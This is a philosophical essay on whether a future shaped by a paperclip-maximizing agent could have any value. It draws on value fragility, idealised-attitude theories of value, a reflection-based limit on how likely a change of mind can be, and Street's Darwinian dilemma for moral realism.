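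Counting goods and bads separately gives the most surprising result. Suppose one happy solar system is enough to reach half the possible value, and goods and bads weigh equally. Now suppose a civilisation fills all 10²² stars within reach, and one part in 10²² of it is bad. The goods are worth almost 1, the maximum, but the bads amount to one solar system's worth and take off at least 0.5, so this nearly perfect civilisation falls short of mostly great. If we instead subtract the bads before applying the ceiling, the civilisation scores almost 1, but this method also has an odd consequence. If some larger number of good galaxies exactly cancels a million bad ones, they are worth nothing together, and adding a single happy solar system would make the whole future mostly great.

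Moorhouse and MacAskill also describe a model in which a future can be worth little even if no component is completely lost. Its value is the product of several factors, each a random number between 0 and 1. Six factors of 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87 average 0.78, but their product is 0.021. With five random factors, the average future is worth about 0.03. A future better than 75 per cent of the others is worth 0.034, and one better than 99.9 per cent is worth 0.48. Value is fragile in this model because the factors are multiplied. If they were averaged, one very low factor would reduce the value much less, so we need some reason to think that happiness, freedom and variety combine in one way and not the other.

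None of this shows that most goals lead to the equivalent of paperclips. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider futures that humanity might plausibly create, while Arbital's thesis concerns goals drawn at random, most of which no human would adopt. A future can also be wonderful and still fall far short of the best feasible one. Moorhouse and MacAskill's "common-sense utopia" has a hundred billion happy, free people, and suffering is rare, yet on a proportional theory it has less than a ten-thousandth of the best feasible value.

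### Whether other people's values would pass

The essay does challenge anyone who expects human values to be safe. People would disagree about its "happiness machines", which feel bliss but have no real autonomy or growth, just as they disagree about hedonium. If the hedonists are right, a rich society full of friendship and achievement has wasted resources that could have supported such machines.

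Carlsmith pursues this worry in *An Even Deeper Atheism*. Some of his friends see nothing wrong with endless bliss or life in an experience machine, which Yudkowsky uses as examples of how a future loses its worth. If they would still think so after reflection, they are in effect paperclip maximizers from Yudkowsky's point of view. Classical utilitarians might also split on reflection into factions with slightly different ideas of the best pleasure, and each would think a galaxy filled with another's hedonium was wasted. Two egoists, Bob and Sally, would conflict too, because each wants the universe for themselves.

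Carlsmith (2024), in *Value fragility and AI takeover*, defines value fragility as the thesis that slightly different value systems tend to lead in importantly different directions under extreme optimisation. This definition doesn't mention human beings. He illustrates it with the blogger Scott Alexander's comparison of moral theories to train lines that share a track through a city centre and then head for opposite ends of the region. Utilitarians and religious believers, for example, agree that stealing from the poor is wrong. But at the extreme, the utilitarian might fill the universe with rats on heroin, and the believer might have us sing hymns forever inside giant cubes of semiprecious stone.

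Carlsmith thinks nobody has yet defended the convenient reply that people, who have similar brains and upbringings, would come to agree if they thought for long enough. Yudkowsky argues that an AI's goals could drift almost anywhere as it reflects, because observation can expose a false prediction but not a mistaken goal. The same seems true of human goals. Someone who took fragility seriously enough would end up trusting nobody else with the future, and not even her own later self, who might read a book or fall in love and be permanently changed.

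Carlsmith doesn't accept that conclusion, and thinks a great many people would do far better than paperclips. He blames much of the problem on the assumption that one agent will control everything and optimise without limit. Humans have never shared a single utility function, and have relied partly on checks and balances to avoid finding out what any one person would do with absolute power. He doesn't think dividing power is enough, since a society of staple maximizers and thumbtack maximizers could be perfectly balanced and still contain very little worth having. But protecting what is good might require only a share of the power, rather than all of it.

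If he is right that many people would make good futures, small differences in values are not always fatal, even under strong optimisation. Whatever makes these differences harmless between people might also make them harmless in other cases. For example, if human desires are mostly easy to satisfy, two people with different priorities can each get nearly everything they want from a small part of the universe and leave room for the other. Carlsmith asks whether an AI's desires could be made easy to satisfy too. Defenders of the fragility thesis have to explain why the argument applies only to humans, and from a cosmopolitan standpoint, being human is not a sufficient reason.

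A cosmopolitan would not call rival kinds of hedonium worthless just because each faction despises the other's. If both contain real pleasure, she would see something good in both, though perhaps much less than there could have been. A person who cares only about preventing suffering has an unusual reason to accept the paperclips, because a galaxy where nothing can feel contains no suffering, and by that standard no future is better. Such differences stop the cosmopolitan from dismissing a goal merely because it isn't hers, but they don't make her doubt that a galaxy of clocks or gold cubes is worthless when nobody in it has any experiences.

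## Values we might recognise only on reflection

We judge a galaxy of clocks or gold cubes worthless by what we value now. On several well-known theories, value is what we would endorse after learning much more and thinking much longer, which nobody has done yet. Someone who accepts such a theory can therefore ask what entitles us to rule out any future now, even one that consists of paperclips.

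### Theories that tie value to idealised attitudes

The idea goes back at least to Adam Smith. Kauppinen's *Fittingness and Idealization* quotes Smith's claim that only the sympathetic feelings of an "impartial and well-informed spectator" can measure whether a feeling suits its object. In 1952 the philosopher Roderick Firth described such a spectator more exactly. His ideal observer knows all the non-ethical facts, can picture them all vividly, has no personal stake or passion that could bias the verdict, judges consistently, and is otherwise a normal person. For Firth, an ethical claim is true if any such observer would have the matching reaction, which for a claim that something is good is roughly approval.

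Peter Railton (1986) argued that what is good for a person is whatever a fully informed, clear-thinking version of that person would want the actual person to want. In his example, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill and longs for milk, not realising that he is dehydrated and that milk would be hard to digest. A better-informed Lonnie would want him to want clear fluids instead. David Lewis (1989) held that value is whatever we would be disposed to value under ideal conditions, which for him meant imagining the thing as fully and vividly as possible. To value something, in his sense, is to desire to desire it, so a smoker who craves cigarettes but wishes he didn't does not value them.

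Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition, which he described in 2004 as a goal for a powerful AI, applies the idea to humanity as a whole. It is what we would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had matured further together. Our wishes count only where they agree.

Such theories appeal partly because they connect what is good for us with what motivates us. Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, asks why anyone should take an interest in her own good if it need have nothing to do with her motivations. *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good* attributes to desire theorists the similar intuition that the ends by which we judge a person's life should not be completely alien to her own. But the more we idealise a person, the more alien her idealised ends may be to her actual ones.

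If one of these theories is right, we have three reasons to worry about our verdict on paperclips. Reflection might add goods we cannot yet imagine. It might reverse the verdict. Or people might reflect in different ways and reach different conclusions, leaving no single verdict to wait for.

### What unknown goods would do for paperclips

There may be a good as important as friendship that nobody has noticed yet. This possibility is a reason to think better of many strange futures, because the beings in the gas clouds may already have this good. To think better of paperclips, we would need some reason to believe they have it. As far as we know, it is just as likely to be in gravel, or in the stars that the maximizer took apart. There might also be something bad that nobody has noticed. So our ignorance gives us no reason to prefer the paperclip galaxy to the lifeless one it replaced.

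A good that is hard to notice will probably be most common where somebody is looking for it. A civilisation that kept thinking about ethics might discover it and then make more of it. A paperclip maximizer would have no motive to look for it, or to make more of it after coming across it, unless doing so helped produce paperclips.

Reflection might sometimes lead us to see more value in a paperclip maximizer's future. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by MacAskill and Moorhouse on whether people who disagree could still reach a nearly ideal future, lists several things that may be good in themselves and are also useful for most goals, including knowledge, complex systems and feats of engineering. A maximizer would produce some of each. But the essay compares Alice, who wants to own as many books as possible, with Bob, who finds it useful to be well read. Bob will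 almost certainly end up with fewer books. The maximizer is like Bob, since it wants knowledge only for making paperclips. And if knowledge turned out to be worth ten times what we thought, the best futures would be worth more too, so the paperclip future might be no closer to them.

### How likely a reversal can be

Reflection could change our minds about paperclips themselves, but if we are confident that they are worthless, we cannot consistently think such a change is very likely.

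Let W be the claim that a paperclip future is worthless, and let p be a person's present credence in it. Suppose her reflection could end in any of n ways. She thinks it will end in the first way with probability r₁, leaving her with credence q₁ in W, in the second with probability r₂, leaving her with q₂, and so on. If she treats the result of reflection as evidence, q₁ is the credence she thinks W would deserve if reflection ended in the first way. The chance that it ends that way and W is true is then r₁ × q₁. Since these endings cover every possibility, adding up the chances gives her total credence in W:

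p = r₁q₁ + r₂q₂ + … + rₙqₙ

Her present credence must therefore equal the average credence she expects to have later. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen defended a principle of this kind, called "Reflection", in 1984.

Now count as a reversal any ending in which her credence in W falls to q or lower, and let r be the chance of one. The endings with a reversal contribute at most r × q to the average. The others contribute at most 1 − r, because no credence can be higher than 1. So p is at most rq + 1 − r, which gives

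r ≤ (1 − p) / (1 − q)

If she is 99 per cent sure that the paperclip future is worthless, the chance that reflection will lower her credence to 0.5 or below (q = 0.5) can be at most 2 per cent. If she is 99.9 per cent sure, that chance can be at most 0.2 per cent. Conversely, if she thinks there is an even chance that reflection will lower her credence to 0.1, her present credence can be at most 0.55.

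Someone who predicts that we will come to admire paperclips should therefore already have serious doubts about W, but merely saying that we might gives a confident person no reason to become less confident. The constraint requires only consistency and doesn't determine what p should be, so a person who starts at 0.6 can satisfy it just as well.

The constraint also explains what is right about the cosmopolitan attitude. Yudkowsky describes the cosmopolitan as caring about what we would "predictably" come to value. If we can predict that we will learn to value the lives of beings in gas clouds, we should already give those lives some weight. Predicting that we will value them is much easier than predicting exactly what we would find valuable in them.

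### When reflection changes people without informing them

The constraint applies only to changes of mind that a person regards as learning. In *On the Limits of Idealized Values* (2021), Carlsmith imagines an altruist who discovers that a novel regularly turns its readers into egoists and would do the same to her. The novel contains no falsehoods or direct errors of logic. She can predict her later view with complete confidence, but she may well decide that she should not read the book. She has no more reason to become an egoist now than to take a pill that would make her one.

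It is hard to say whether the novel would corrupt her or enlighten her, because either way she will be sure afterwards that it enlightened her. Carlsmith's other example is a machine that gives people such intense bliss that they come to regard time in it as the highest good. The machine might be addictive, or it might have shown them how good an experience can be.

One test is whether the same method could have persuaded her of anything. If an orator could have talked her into the opposite view just as easily, her change of mind is little evidence for her new view. But Carlsmith notes that this test also counts against our love of our home towns, since we would have loved a different town if we had grown up there. The test also doesn't discount the novel's influence, which may depend on its content.

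Reflection also produces ideas that nobody had considered. To use the formula, the person has to list the ways her reflection might end and say what she would believe after each, which she can't do for an argument she hasn't thought of. At best she can set aside some probability for "something I have missed" and guess which way it would change her beliefs. The usual rules of probability also assume that she already knows every logical consequence of her beliefs, but much of reflection is working those consequences out. The constraint therefore can't give precise numbers to people who think as we do, though it can still guide her. If she expects working out the consequences to lower her confidence, she has a reason to be less confident now.

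### What the record of moral progress shows

A critic might accept all this and argue that our starting value of p was too high. Our ancestors were certain about many moral questions, and we think they were wrong about a good number of them. If we now reject a fifth of such confident verdicts, perhaps we should start with p at about 0.8, unless we can say what makes the verdict on paperclips different.

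Most of the moral verdicts that people later overturned had excluded beings whose thoughts and feelings others had ignored or denied, whereas nobody can discover that a paperclip has thoughts or feelings.

However, this pattern may partly reflect who could complain. Forethought points out that mistreated groups won much of their ground themselves, through persuasion, protest and strikes. Chickens can't do this, and people slaughter about 200 million of them every day. Forethought adds that we could design digital minds that never complain about their servitude. Paperclips couldn't complain either, so their absence from the record is weaker evidence against them than it seems. But anyone who looks at chickens can find behaviour and nervous systems that suggest pain, and paperclips have neither.

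Concern for species, rivers and landscapes fits the pattern less well. In 1949 the American forester Aldo Leopold proposed extending the moral community to soils, waters, plants and animals, and in 2017 New Zealand's parliament made the Whanganui River a legal person. A species feels nothing beyond what its members feel, and nobody has found that a river feels anything. Some of this concern is for those who live with the river, including the Māori communities who regard it as an ancestor. But some people value rivers and species for their own sake, and many of them reached that view by thinking about it. So we can't say that reflection extends concern only to minds.

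This is only a partial counterexample, because the people who made the change usually mention things that paperclips lack. A river has a long history and supports living things, and a lost species can't be replaced. These concerns, like Routley's case of the last people, count against the maximizer.

Reflection can also narrow our concern. People have made offerings to idols and tried to placate storms, and many stopped when they no longer believed that anyone was listening. In Carlsmith's example, Alfred wants his puppy, Doggo, to be happy, but Doggo is a simple robot that mischievous aliens built and that feels nothing. If Alfred knew this, he would stop caring about Doggo in that way. We already know that paperclips feel nothing.

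Forethought doubts that we can learn much about reflection from the historical record. Liberal values may have spread in a single wave that could easily have carried different values, for instance if the industrial revolution had happened in China. They may suit industrial economies and not outlast them. Or pressure from other people may have caused much of the change. In 1890, after intense pressure from the American government, the president of the Mormon church announced a revelation against polygamy, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. Forethought also points out that some changes look like moral decline on particular theories. Total utilitarians, who want as much wellbeing as possible, may regret that American families shrank, since otherwise more than a billion people might now be enjoying life in the United States.

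If these explanations are right, the defender of the exclusion argument can't rely heavily on the pattern of past changes. Neither can the critic, since verdicts that people gave up because of trade or conquest don't show that reflection overturns a fifth of what people are sure of.

### Whether a fully informed judge is possible

So far we have assumed that reflection would end somewhere definite. Sobel (1994) argues in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* that theories that rely on a fully informed self are unworkable. To judge between possible lives, such a self would have to know what each is like, and she may not be able to learn this from a written report. If she lives the lives one after another, the earlier ones will affect the later ones. For example, someone who remembers Paris can't find out what it is like to live contentedly in one valley and never hear of anywhere else,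 because not knowing about places like Paris is part of that life.

If we wiped the judge's memory after each life and restored all her memories at the end, she would have to weigh thousands of remembered lives, each of which had taught her to care about different things. There may be no single right way to do this. Murphy (1999) quotes Sobel's complaint that the limitations we idealise away "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value". A judge without these limitations may no longer be able to value the lives as she did while living them.

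Rosati (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, starts with choices such as whether to lead a religious or a secular life, or whether to work in the arts or in business. Whichever we chose, we would become a different person, with different loves and hates, and would come to value some of what we had chosen. Rosati doubts that anyone could take up all these perspectives at once. Even if someone could, she might be so unlike us that we would have no reason to let her preferences define our good.

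*Well-Being and Changing Preferences* describes the problem as finding a stable standard of well-being when the preferences that set it are unstable. Suppose that being married would make you long to be single, and being single would make you long to be married. Whichever life you chose would be the worse one by the preferences you had while living it. This problem affects theories that rely on preferences alone, and also theories that use them only to break ties between equally worthwhile lives.

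This is a serious problem for ranking the best futures, because an ideal judge would have to know what it is like to drift through a gas cloud for centuries and weigh that against being human. A paperclip galaxy whose maker feels nothing doesn't pose this problem, because it contains no experience for the judge to understand.

### Choosing a way to reflect

A fully informed judge would still have to decide what to do with the information. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. This "galaxy Joe" shows him an ideal world in which patterns of light bounce between tiny, intricate mirrors, computing something Carlsmith cannot understand. Galaxy Joe says it is a bit like happiness, and compares it to abstract jazz. Asked whether it is conscious, he says the closest short answer is no. He adds that making a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake.

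Carlsmith can't tell whether galaxy Joe has seen something precious or gone wrong, and he looks for a way to decide. Full information won't be enough if, as he assumes, facts alone can't tell us what to want for its own sake. He might choose the method of reflection he now prefers, but his preferences about that may also conflict or be mistaken. Or he might choose the method he would approve of after reflecting, but far too many methods would pass that test. If someone brainwashed him into wanting paperclips, he might well approve of the brainwashing afterwards.

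He could also try to have other versions of himself check every step, but then he would want someone to check the checkers. There is also no obvious reason to stop at ten copies thinking for a thousand years rather than a hundred copies thinking for a million.

Carlsmith concludes that at some point we have to choose which imagined selves to listen to, and that nothing about those selves determines our choice. A friend of his was distressed that his own idealised self might be like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter novels. Carlsmith replies that the friend is free to reject this self, even if every way of idealising him leads to it. On this view, we wouldn't have to accept paperclips just because some process would make us want them. But in rejecting paperclips now, we would then be partly making a decision, and not only predicting what a better judge would discover.

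### How far people would agree

MacAskill and Moorhouse ask whether most people with power would come to understand what makes the future good and also want to pursue it. Wanting to pursue it here means trying to do what is best, whatever that turns out to be. Someone who wants to help the poor, and would want this just as much after learning that something else mattered more, doesn't have this aim.

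People with different values already agree on a great deal. Hedonists and people who think satisfied preferences make a life go well can both support better hospitals, because health is useful for almost everything. Forethought expects this agreement to weaken as technology improves. Once everyone is healthy, hedonists might redesign lives around undifferentiated bliss, leaving hardly any of the satisfied preferences that the other group values.

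People have also done very little reflecting so far, and their values could move much further apart as they do more. If reflection were partly like taking steps in random directions, the typical distance between two independent walkers who started at the same spot would grow with the square root of the number of steps, so a hundred times as many steps would put them about ten times as far apart.

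Even people who came to share a theory might disagree about its details, like Carlsmith's rival factions of utilitarians. If there are no mind-independent facts about value, MacAskill and Moorhouse see little reason for everyone to reach the same answers. They compare relying on shared human preferences to hoping that two people will pick the same needle from an enormous haystack. If there are such facts, agreement is more likely, but the truth may seem so alien that people don't want to act on it. Many people wouldn't follow the advice of their more reflective selves anyway. You may suspect that after countless years of ethical reflection you would spend less on your partner's birthday present, but still buy the one you had planned to.

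Disagreement doesn't have to ruin the future, because people can trade. In the essay's example, most people want a pleasant, familiar utopia and a minority are total utilitarians. If the majority took the Milky Way and the minority took every other reachable galaxy, each group would get almost everything it wants. People who want bliss and people who want wisdom might also agree to create beings who are both blissful and wise.

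Trade does less for groups that want more of everything and disagree about its best use. Two people who worship different gods may have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist. Threats are a more serious problem, because someone who doesn't care about animals could threaten to torment them to extort resources from someone who does. MacAskill and Moorhouse think the prospect of trade justifies more optimism than the narrow target first suggests, but they don't conclude that a mostly great future is likely. MacAskill once put the expected value of the future, given that we survive, at under 1 per cent of what it might be, and now puts it at 5 to 10 per cent.

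### Whose reflection counts

Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal extrapolates only human wishes, so animals would count only as far as humans came to care about them. Critics compare this with consulting only men, or only the chief executive of the company that built the AI. Either might work out well for everyone else if those consulted became generous enough on reflection, but we wouldn't accept it on that basis. Our treatment of farm animals gives us little reason to accept that risk for other species. For example, people who love nature might fill new planets with wildlife without considering how much the animals would suffer.

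But it is hard to make sense of extrapolating the animals' own wishes. Carlsmith wonders whether, before putting down a sick dog, we should consult a being with a vast brain that had once been that dog. The same question about an ant seems stranger still, and if we can ask what an ant would want with full information, it is unclear why we can't ask the same about a rock. A more modest approach would be to count animals' interests directly, such as their interest in avoiding pain, without claiming to know what philosophy they would arrive at.

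Counting animals' welfare could greatly change how we rank futures. A galaxy of forested planets might fall from near the top to below an empty galaxy if most of its animals led miserable lives. The paperclip galaxy would then move up the ranking, but only because the forested one had fallen. Paperclips would still have no value in themselves except to an agent that already wants them.

### What divergence puts in doubt

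If different routes of reflection lead to different values, there may be no fact about which future is best, but some futures could still be better than others. Carlsmith thinks it unlikely that many of his possible idealised selves would try to maximise helium or eat as many bricks as they could. Even if these selves disagreed about almost everything else, he could still treat brick-eating as a mistake. Defenders of extrapolated volition often make a similar reply. Some would be content with a future picked at random from those that reasonable methods of reflection would choose, and they don't expect paperclips to be among them.

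The picture of people walking off in random directions supports this reply up to a point. The further they scatter, the less likely they are to agree, but the smaller the share who end up with any particular odd view, such as that paperclips are the only thing worth having. It is much easier to end up thinking that paperclips have some value, since a person could come to prize durability or sheer number and find that paperclips have both. She would still need a reason to rank them above things that last longer or are more numerous.

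So divergence mainly threatens the ranking of good futures. It would threaten the exclusion of paperclips if some route led to them that we could not fairly dismiss as brainwashing. We can't rule this out by definition, because our standards for a fair route are themselves partly ethical. But nobody has described such a route in any detail, and under the constraint on credences, we can't become much less confident merely because one might exist.

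Galaxy Joe's mirrors are harder to judge than paperclips. They aren't conscious, and an outsider might see them as a pointless pattern copied across the sky. But Joe started with human values and learned a great deal before choosing them, and he says they have something in common with happiness. A person can be almost certain that paperclips are worthless and much less certain about the mirrors, even though no one would be there to enjoy either.

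## Whether value could lie beyond anything we would endorse

If value is whatever we would endorse on reflection, paperclips can be good only if we would endorse them on reflection. But value may not depend on our attitudes. In that case, a paperclip maximizer could be making something precious even if no human would ever come to think so.

Whether value could lie beyond anything we would endorse is a question in metaethics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Metaethics* describes the field as the attempt to understand what moral thought and talk presuppose. Among other things, metaethicists ask whether there are moral facts and how anyone could learn them.

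### Four views of what value is

Moral realists think that at least some truths about value hold whatever anyone's attitudes are, including the attitudes we would have after reflection. Sharon Street's *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006) illustrates this with the claim that Hitler was morally depraved. The claim would have been false if Hitler had valued peace and human rights, but for a realist its truth doesn't depend on what he or anyone else thinks about depravity.

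Constructivists think truths about value follow from the standpoint of someone who already values things. On the version Street describes, you have a reason to do something if you would still think you had one after making your values consistent with one another and with the facts. Subjectivists think a claim about value is true or false depending on what some person or group actually cares about, so "paperclips are worthless" means roughly that we don't care about them. Error theorists think claims about value are meant to describe facts that do not exist, so nothing is really good or bad.

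| View | Could paperclips turn out to be valuable? | What would count as knowing that they are not? |
|---|---|---|
| Realism | Yes, even if nobody would ever agree on reflection | Judging them worthless by a method that is reliable about value |
| Constructivism | Only for an agent whose own values, made consistent, favour them | Showing that our values, made consistent, do not favour them |
| Subjectivism | Only for someone who cares about them | Knowing what we care about and what paperclips are like |
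| Error theory | No | Knowing that nothing has value |

Theories that tie value to idealised attitudes are not realist by Street's definition. Suppose that Ann, if fully informed, would want herself to want a long life. On Railton's theory, a long life is good for her, but it would stop being good if her attitudes changed enough. A realist can say that it might be good for her even then.

Error theory supports the exclusion argument's conclusion but makes it useless. If it is true, paperclips are worthless, but so is the galaxy of beings in gas clouds, and neither is better than the other.

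When realists say that paperclips could be valuable, they usually mean only that we might be wrong to think them worthless. Many realists think the basic truths about value are necessary, like those of arithmetic. On that view, if paperclips are worthless, they could never have been valuable. But we can still doubt whether they are worthless, just as we can doubt the answer to a long calculation.

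### Indifference to future Tuesdays

Realists often argue that some preferences are mistaken even in a person who reasons perfectly well. The best-known example comes from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), which Bostrom quotes when he discusses paperclip goals. A man cares in the ordinary way about all his future pleasures and pains except those that will fall on a Tuesday. He would rather face agony next Tuesday than the mildest pain on any other day. When Tuesday arrives, he minds the agony as much as anyone would.

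Parfit thinks this preference is irrational. Bostrom takes no side, because the man could still be highly intelligent in Bostrom's narrow sense.

This man cares about pain on six days of the week and ignores it on the seventh for no reason, so we can criticise him partly by his own standards. The maximizer makes no such exception, so we can't criticise it that way. A closer match to him would be a maximizer that ignored paperclips made on Tuesdays. To show that the ordinary maximizer is irrational, a realist has to reject its whole aim and argue that the shape of a piece of wire is no more a reason to make it than the day of the week is a reason to ignore pain.

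In a 2009 paper, *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference*, Street argues that Parfit's man looks less irrational once we fill in the details. A reply on a philosophy blog, *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), sets out her two versions of him. If the man minds the pain when Tuesday comes, then on Monday he plots to make sure he will suffer the next day, and on Tuesday he tries to undo the plot. If he stays indifferent even during the pain, he may be like a Buddhist monk who remains calm on hot coals. The post calls this second man Indy, and he feels detached from pain every Tuesday, perhaps because of some bizarre evolutionary history.

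The post objects that Indy isn't really indifferent to Tuesdays. If he were locked in a dungeon without a calendar, he could work out that it was Tuesday by noticing that pain no longer bothered him. To test whether he is truly indifferent, we could offer him a choice between moderate suffering on a Wednesday and intense suffering on a Tuesday, caused by a machine that stops him from detaching himself. If he picks Wednesday, he does care about suffering on Tuesdays. If he picks Tuesday, he seems as irrational as Parfit's man.

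### The maximizer as a coherent eccentric

Street's paper defends ideally coherent eccentrics in general, her term for people whose odd values would survive perfect reasoning. A standard example is a Caligula who wants to torture people for fun and has no other value that conflicts with this. On a constructivist view like Street's, he makes no mistake. Critics use this case as an objection to constructivism, since the view seems to imply that he has a good reason to torture.

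A paperclip maximizer is an even purer case, because it has only one value and therefore no conflicts between values. According to the constructivist, neither of us is wrong when it acts on its reason to make paperclips and we act on our reason to stop it.

A choice like Indy's can also test our sympathy for the maximizer. Someone who feels some sympathy for it may be picturing an agent that enjoys its paperclips. If we offer it a thousand paperclips with great pleasure or a thousand and one with none, it will take the thousand and one. Any sympathy that rested on its pleasure should then disappear, and many people will find the bare preference for paperclips as pointless as a preference for agony on Tuesdays. But the maximizer has still made no error in reasoning, and a constructivist will say that "pointless" again only expresses our own values. The thought experiment can therefore clarify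 the realist's intuition without showing that it detects any fact about value.

### The Darwinian dilemma

In an earlier paper, Street asks why a realist should trust such intuitions at all. She argues that natural selection has greatly influenced what people value. Nearly everywhere, people think their survival matters, they owe more to their own children than to strangers, and they should return favours. A creature that valued the opposite would run off cliffs and attack its young, so it would leave few descendants.

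Evolution probably influenced our values indirectly. People may inherit older, wordless tendencies, some of which chimpanzees seem to share, but they don't inherit judgments such as "I ought to return favours". If we had evolved more like lions, males might feel they ought to kill offspring that weren't theirs, and females might not hold it against them. Street admits that much of this is speculative, and claims only that her conclusion follows if the evolutionary story is roughly right.

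A realist must explain how this history relates to the independent truths about value. If there is no relation, our values could match those truths only by luck, just as a boat steered by the wind and tides could reach Bermuda only by luck.

If there is a relation, Street thinks the realist has to say that selection favoured ancestors who could grasp truths about value. She calls this the tracking account and considers it bad science. An animal gains by noticing a fire or a predator, but most animals would gain nothing by detecting very low-frequency electromagnetic waves, and it is hard to see how noticing an independent truth about value would help either. A simpler explanation is that parents who judged that they should care for their young did so, and left more descendants as a result, whether or not the judgment was true. This also explains why people so readily treat outsiders worse,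 which the tracking account can't explain if outsiders matter just as much.

Selection can explain our verdict on paperclips in the same way. An ancestor who treasured bent twigs for their own sake would have wasted time that others spent on food and children. So we would probably call paperclips worthless whether or not they were. Let G be the claim that paperclips are good, and let E be the fact that we judge them worthless. Then

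odds of G given E = (odds of G before considering E) × P(E | G) / P(E | not G)

If the truth about value made no difference to selection, the ratio of the two probabilities is 1, and our verdict does not change the odds.

This argument helps the case for paperclips less than it seems to, because it removes the evidence against them without providing any for them. Suppose that someone who sets aside all her intuitions guesses that one kind of thing in a thousand is good. She should give paperclips a one-in-a-thousand chance of being good, but she should give happiness and friendship the same chance, because selection explains our fondness for those too. She could still say that paperclips are probably worthless, but she could no longer rank them below a galaxy of happy strangers. She would also have no good basis for her one-in-a-thousand guess without her intuitions.

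### Whether realists can answer it

In *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, Artiga (2015) defends the tracking account against the three main objections to it. Parfit also thought that selection might have given us an ability to respond to reasons, just as it gave giraffes long necks. Even if they are right, selection could have shaped this ability only through things that affected our ancestors' reproduction, such as injuries, children and cheats. Our ancestors never had to judge a galaxy of paperclips, so the realist also needs this ability to extend reliably to very unfamiliar cases, as our ability to count a few animals extends to counting stars.

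Another possibility is that our grasp of value is a by-product of abilities that evolved for other purposes, as our ability to do astrophysics surely is. Street replies that an ability to detect independent truths about value would be too specialised to arise by accident, just as a fully developed eye would be. With general intelligence alone, we can work out that paperclips have no experiences, but we can't conclude that this makes them worthless unless we already know that experience matters.

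Realists can also hope that reflection has corrected many of the errors evolution left us with. Street grants that reflection has greatly changed what people value. But we can test a value only against our other values, so she thinks reflection will not bring us closer to the truth if most of them are wrong. Realists who identify value with some natural fact, such as wellbeing, have the same difficulty. They can find out whether a paperclip has wellbeing, but they must rely on the disputed judgments to show that value is the same thing as wellbeing.

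Or a realist might start with a judgment about value, such as that survival is usually good. Selection pushed us towards valuing survival, so in this case it pushed us towards the truth. But a maximizer could defend its own values in much the same way. It could start with the judgment that paperclips are good, note that its training had led it to value them, and conclude that its training was reliable. Street points out that any good scientific explanation of our values raises her dilemma, not just an evolutionary one.

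The realist can answer that her starting point is true and the maximizer's is false. She can't prove this without assuming some values, but nobody can prove that memory is reliable without relying on memory. This is a fair reply to someone who demands a proof from nothing. It lets the realist go on believing that paperclips are worthless, though it gives her no new evidence.

T. M. Scanlon defends a kind of realism on which different subjects, such as mathematics and ethics, have their own standards of truth. *Reason monolithism* (2023) argues that his view works without a tracking relation, and so avoids Street's dilemma as she formulated it, but runs into another version. The problem might return with the maximizer, which could have a subject of its own, with strict standards by which the shape of a paperclip counts in favour of making one. Scanlon would then have to explain why our standards,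 rather than the maximizer's, determine what anyone has reason to do.

Many realists regard pain as their strongest case, since it seems bad whatever anyone thinks about it. Street responds by citing patients who report, after certain drugs or operations, that they have the same sensation as before but no longer mind it. If pain is only the sensation, it is hard to see why it must be bad for someone who has come to enjoy it. If pain has to include the dislike, its badness depends on an attitude. Defenders of realism reply that they can accept this. On their reading, Parfit and Thomas Nagel, another leading realist, thought that the badness of pain was independent of anyone's beliefs about whether pain is bad, but not of the sufferer's unreflective dislike.

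This seems to me the most promising realist reply, but it supports only the claim that some experiences are good or bad. To exclude paperclips, we also need to know that they have no other kind of value, and Moore's early view of unseen beauty shows that an able realist can doubt that everything good involves experience. A realist should therefore be somewhat less sure than a constructivist that paperclips are worthless.

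### Why the maximizer might not be mistaken

Yudkowsky argues in *No Universally Compelling Arguments* (June 2008) that for any argument, some possible mind would reject it. He considers all the minds that someone could specify in a trillion bits or fewer. There could be about 2 to the power of a trillion of these, and a claim about all of them is false if even one is an exception. This doesn't prove his conclusion, since some claims are true of every mind as a matter of logic. His physical argument is stronger. If a mind accepts an argument when one of its transistors outputs +3 volts, we could build a nearly identical mind with a mechanism that switches the output to −3 volts at that moment, so that it doesn't accept the argument.

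He makes the same point about reasoning outside ethics. Suppose we have drawn four red balls and one white one from a barrel. A standard rule estimates the chance that the next ball will be red by adding one to the number of reds and two to the number of draws, which gives (4 + 1)/(5 + 2), or 5/7. A mind that began with different expectations about the barrel could obey the laws of probability and arrive at 2/7. There can still be a fact about what is in the barrel, just as there can be facts about value even if nobody can argue the maximizer out of its goal.

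Yudkowsky's argument defeats moral internalism in Arbital's unusual sense, the view that the truth about value would compel every powerful mind. It doesn't refute internalism in the usual sense, which only ties a person's motives to her own judgments of value. Street assumes a version of the usual view.

If Arbital's internalism were true, a sufficiently powerful paperclip maximizer would give up its goal. Internalism in the usual sense allows it to keep the goal, as long as it either judges nothing else better or wants paperclips more than it wants what it judges better. It can also know exactly which things we call good without judging them good itself, just as an atheist can know which foods are kosher without thinking she should avoid foods that aren't.

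In *The Meaning of Right* (July 2008), Yudkowsky explains what he thinks words like "should" mean. In his account, "good" refers to things like life, happiness, truth, art and freedom, and to what our concern for them would become on reflection. Our values determine which things the word refers to, but those things are not good because we value them. If a pill made everyone love paperclips, the paperclips would still be worthless, because we are judging them by what "good" means now, before anyone has taken the pill.

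The paperclip maximizer isn't mistaken about goodness. It may know better than we do what would make a galaxy good, but it has no interest in making a good galaxy. It tries to find the action that will lead to the most paperclips, and it may succeed every time. On Yudkowsky's account, it is still simply true that its future is worthless.

In her 2006 paper, Street calls this kind of move "rigidifying", because it uses our actual attitudes to fix what a word refers to, and she doesn't count it as realism. Aliens with different values could fix their own word "good" in the same way. If we then said the good was one thing and they said it was another, neither of us would be wrong, because our words would refer to different things.

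Yudkowsky can accept that aliens and maximizers mean something different by "good" than we do, but this is harder to accept about other people. A hedonist and someone who loves variety might still disagree about hedonium after unlimited reflection. On Yudkowsky's account, they might then mean different things by "good", although they seem to be arguing about the same question.

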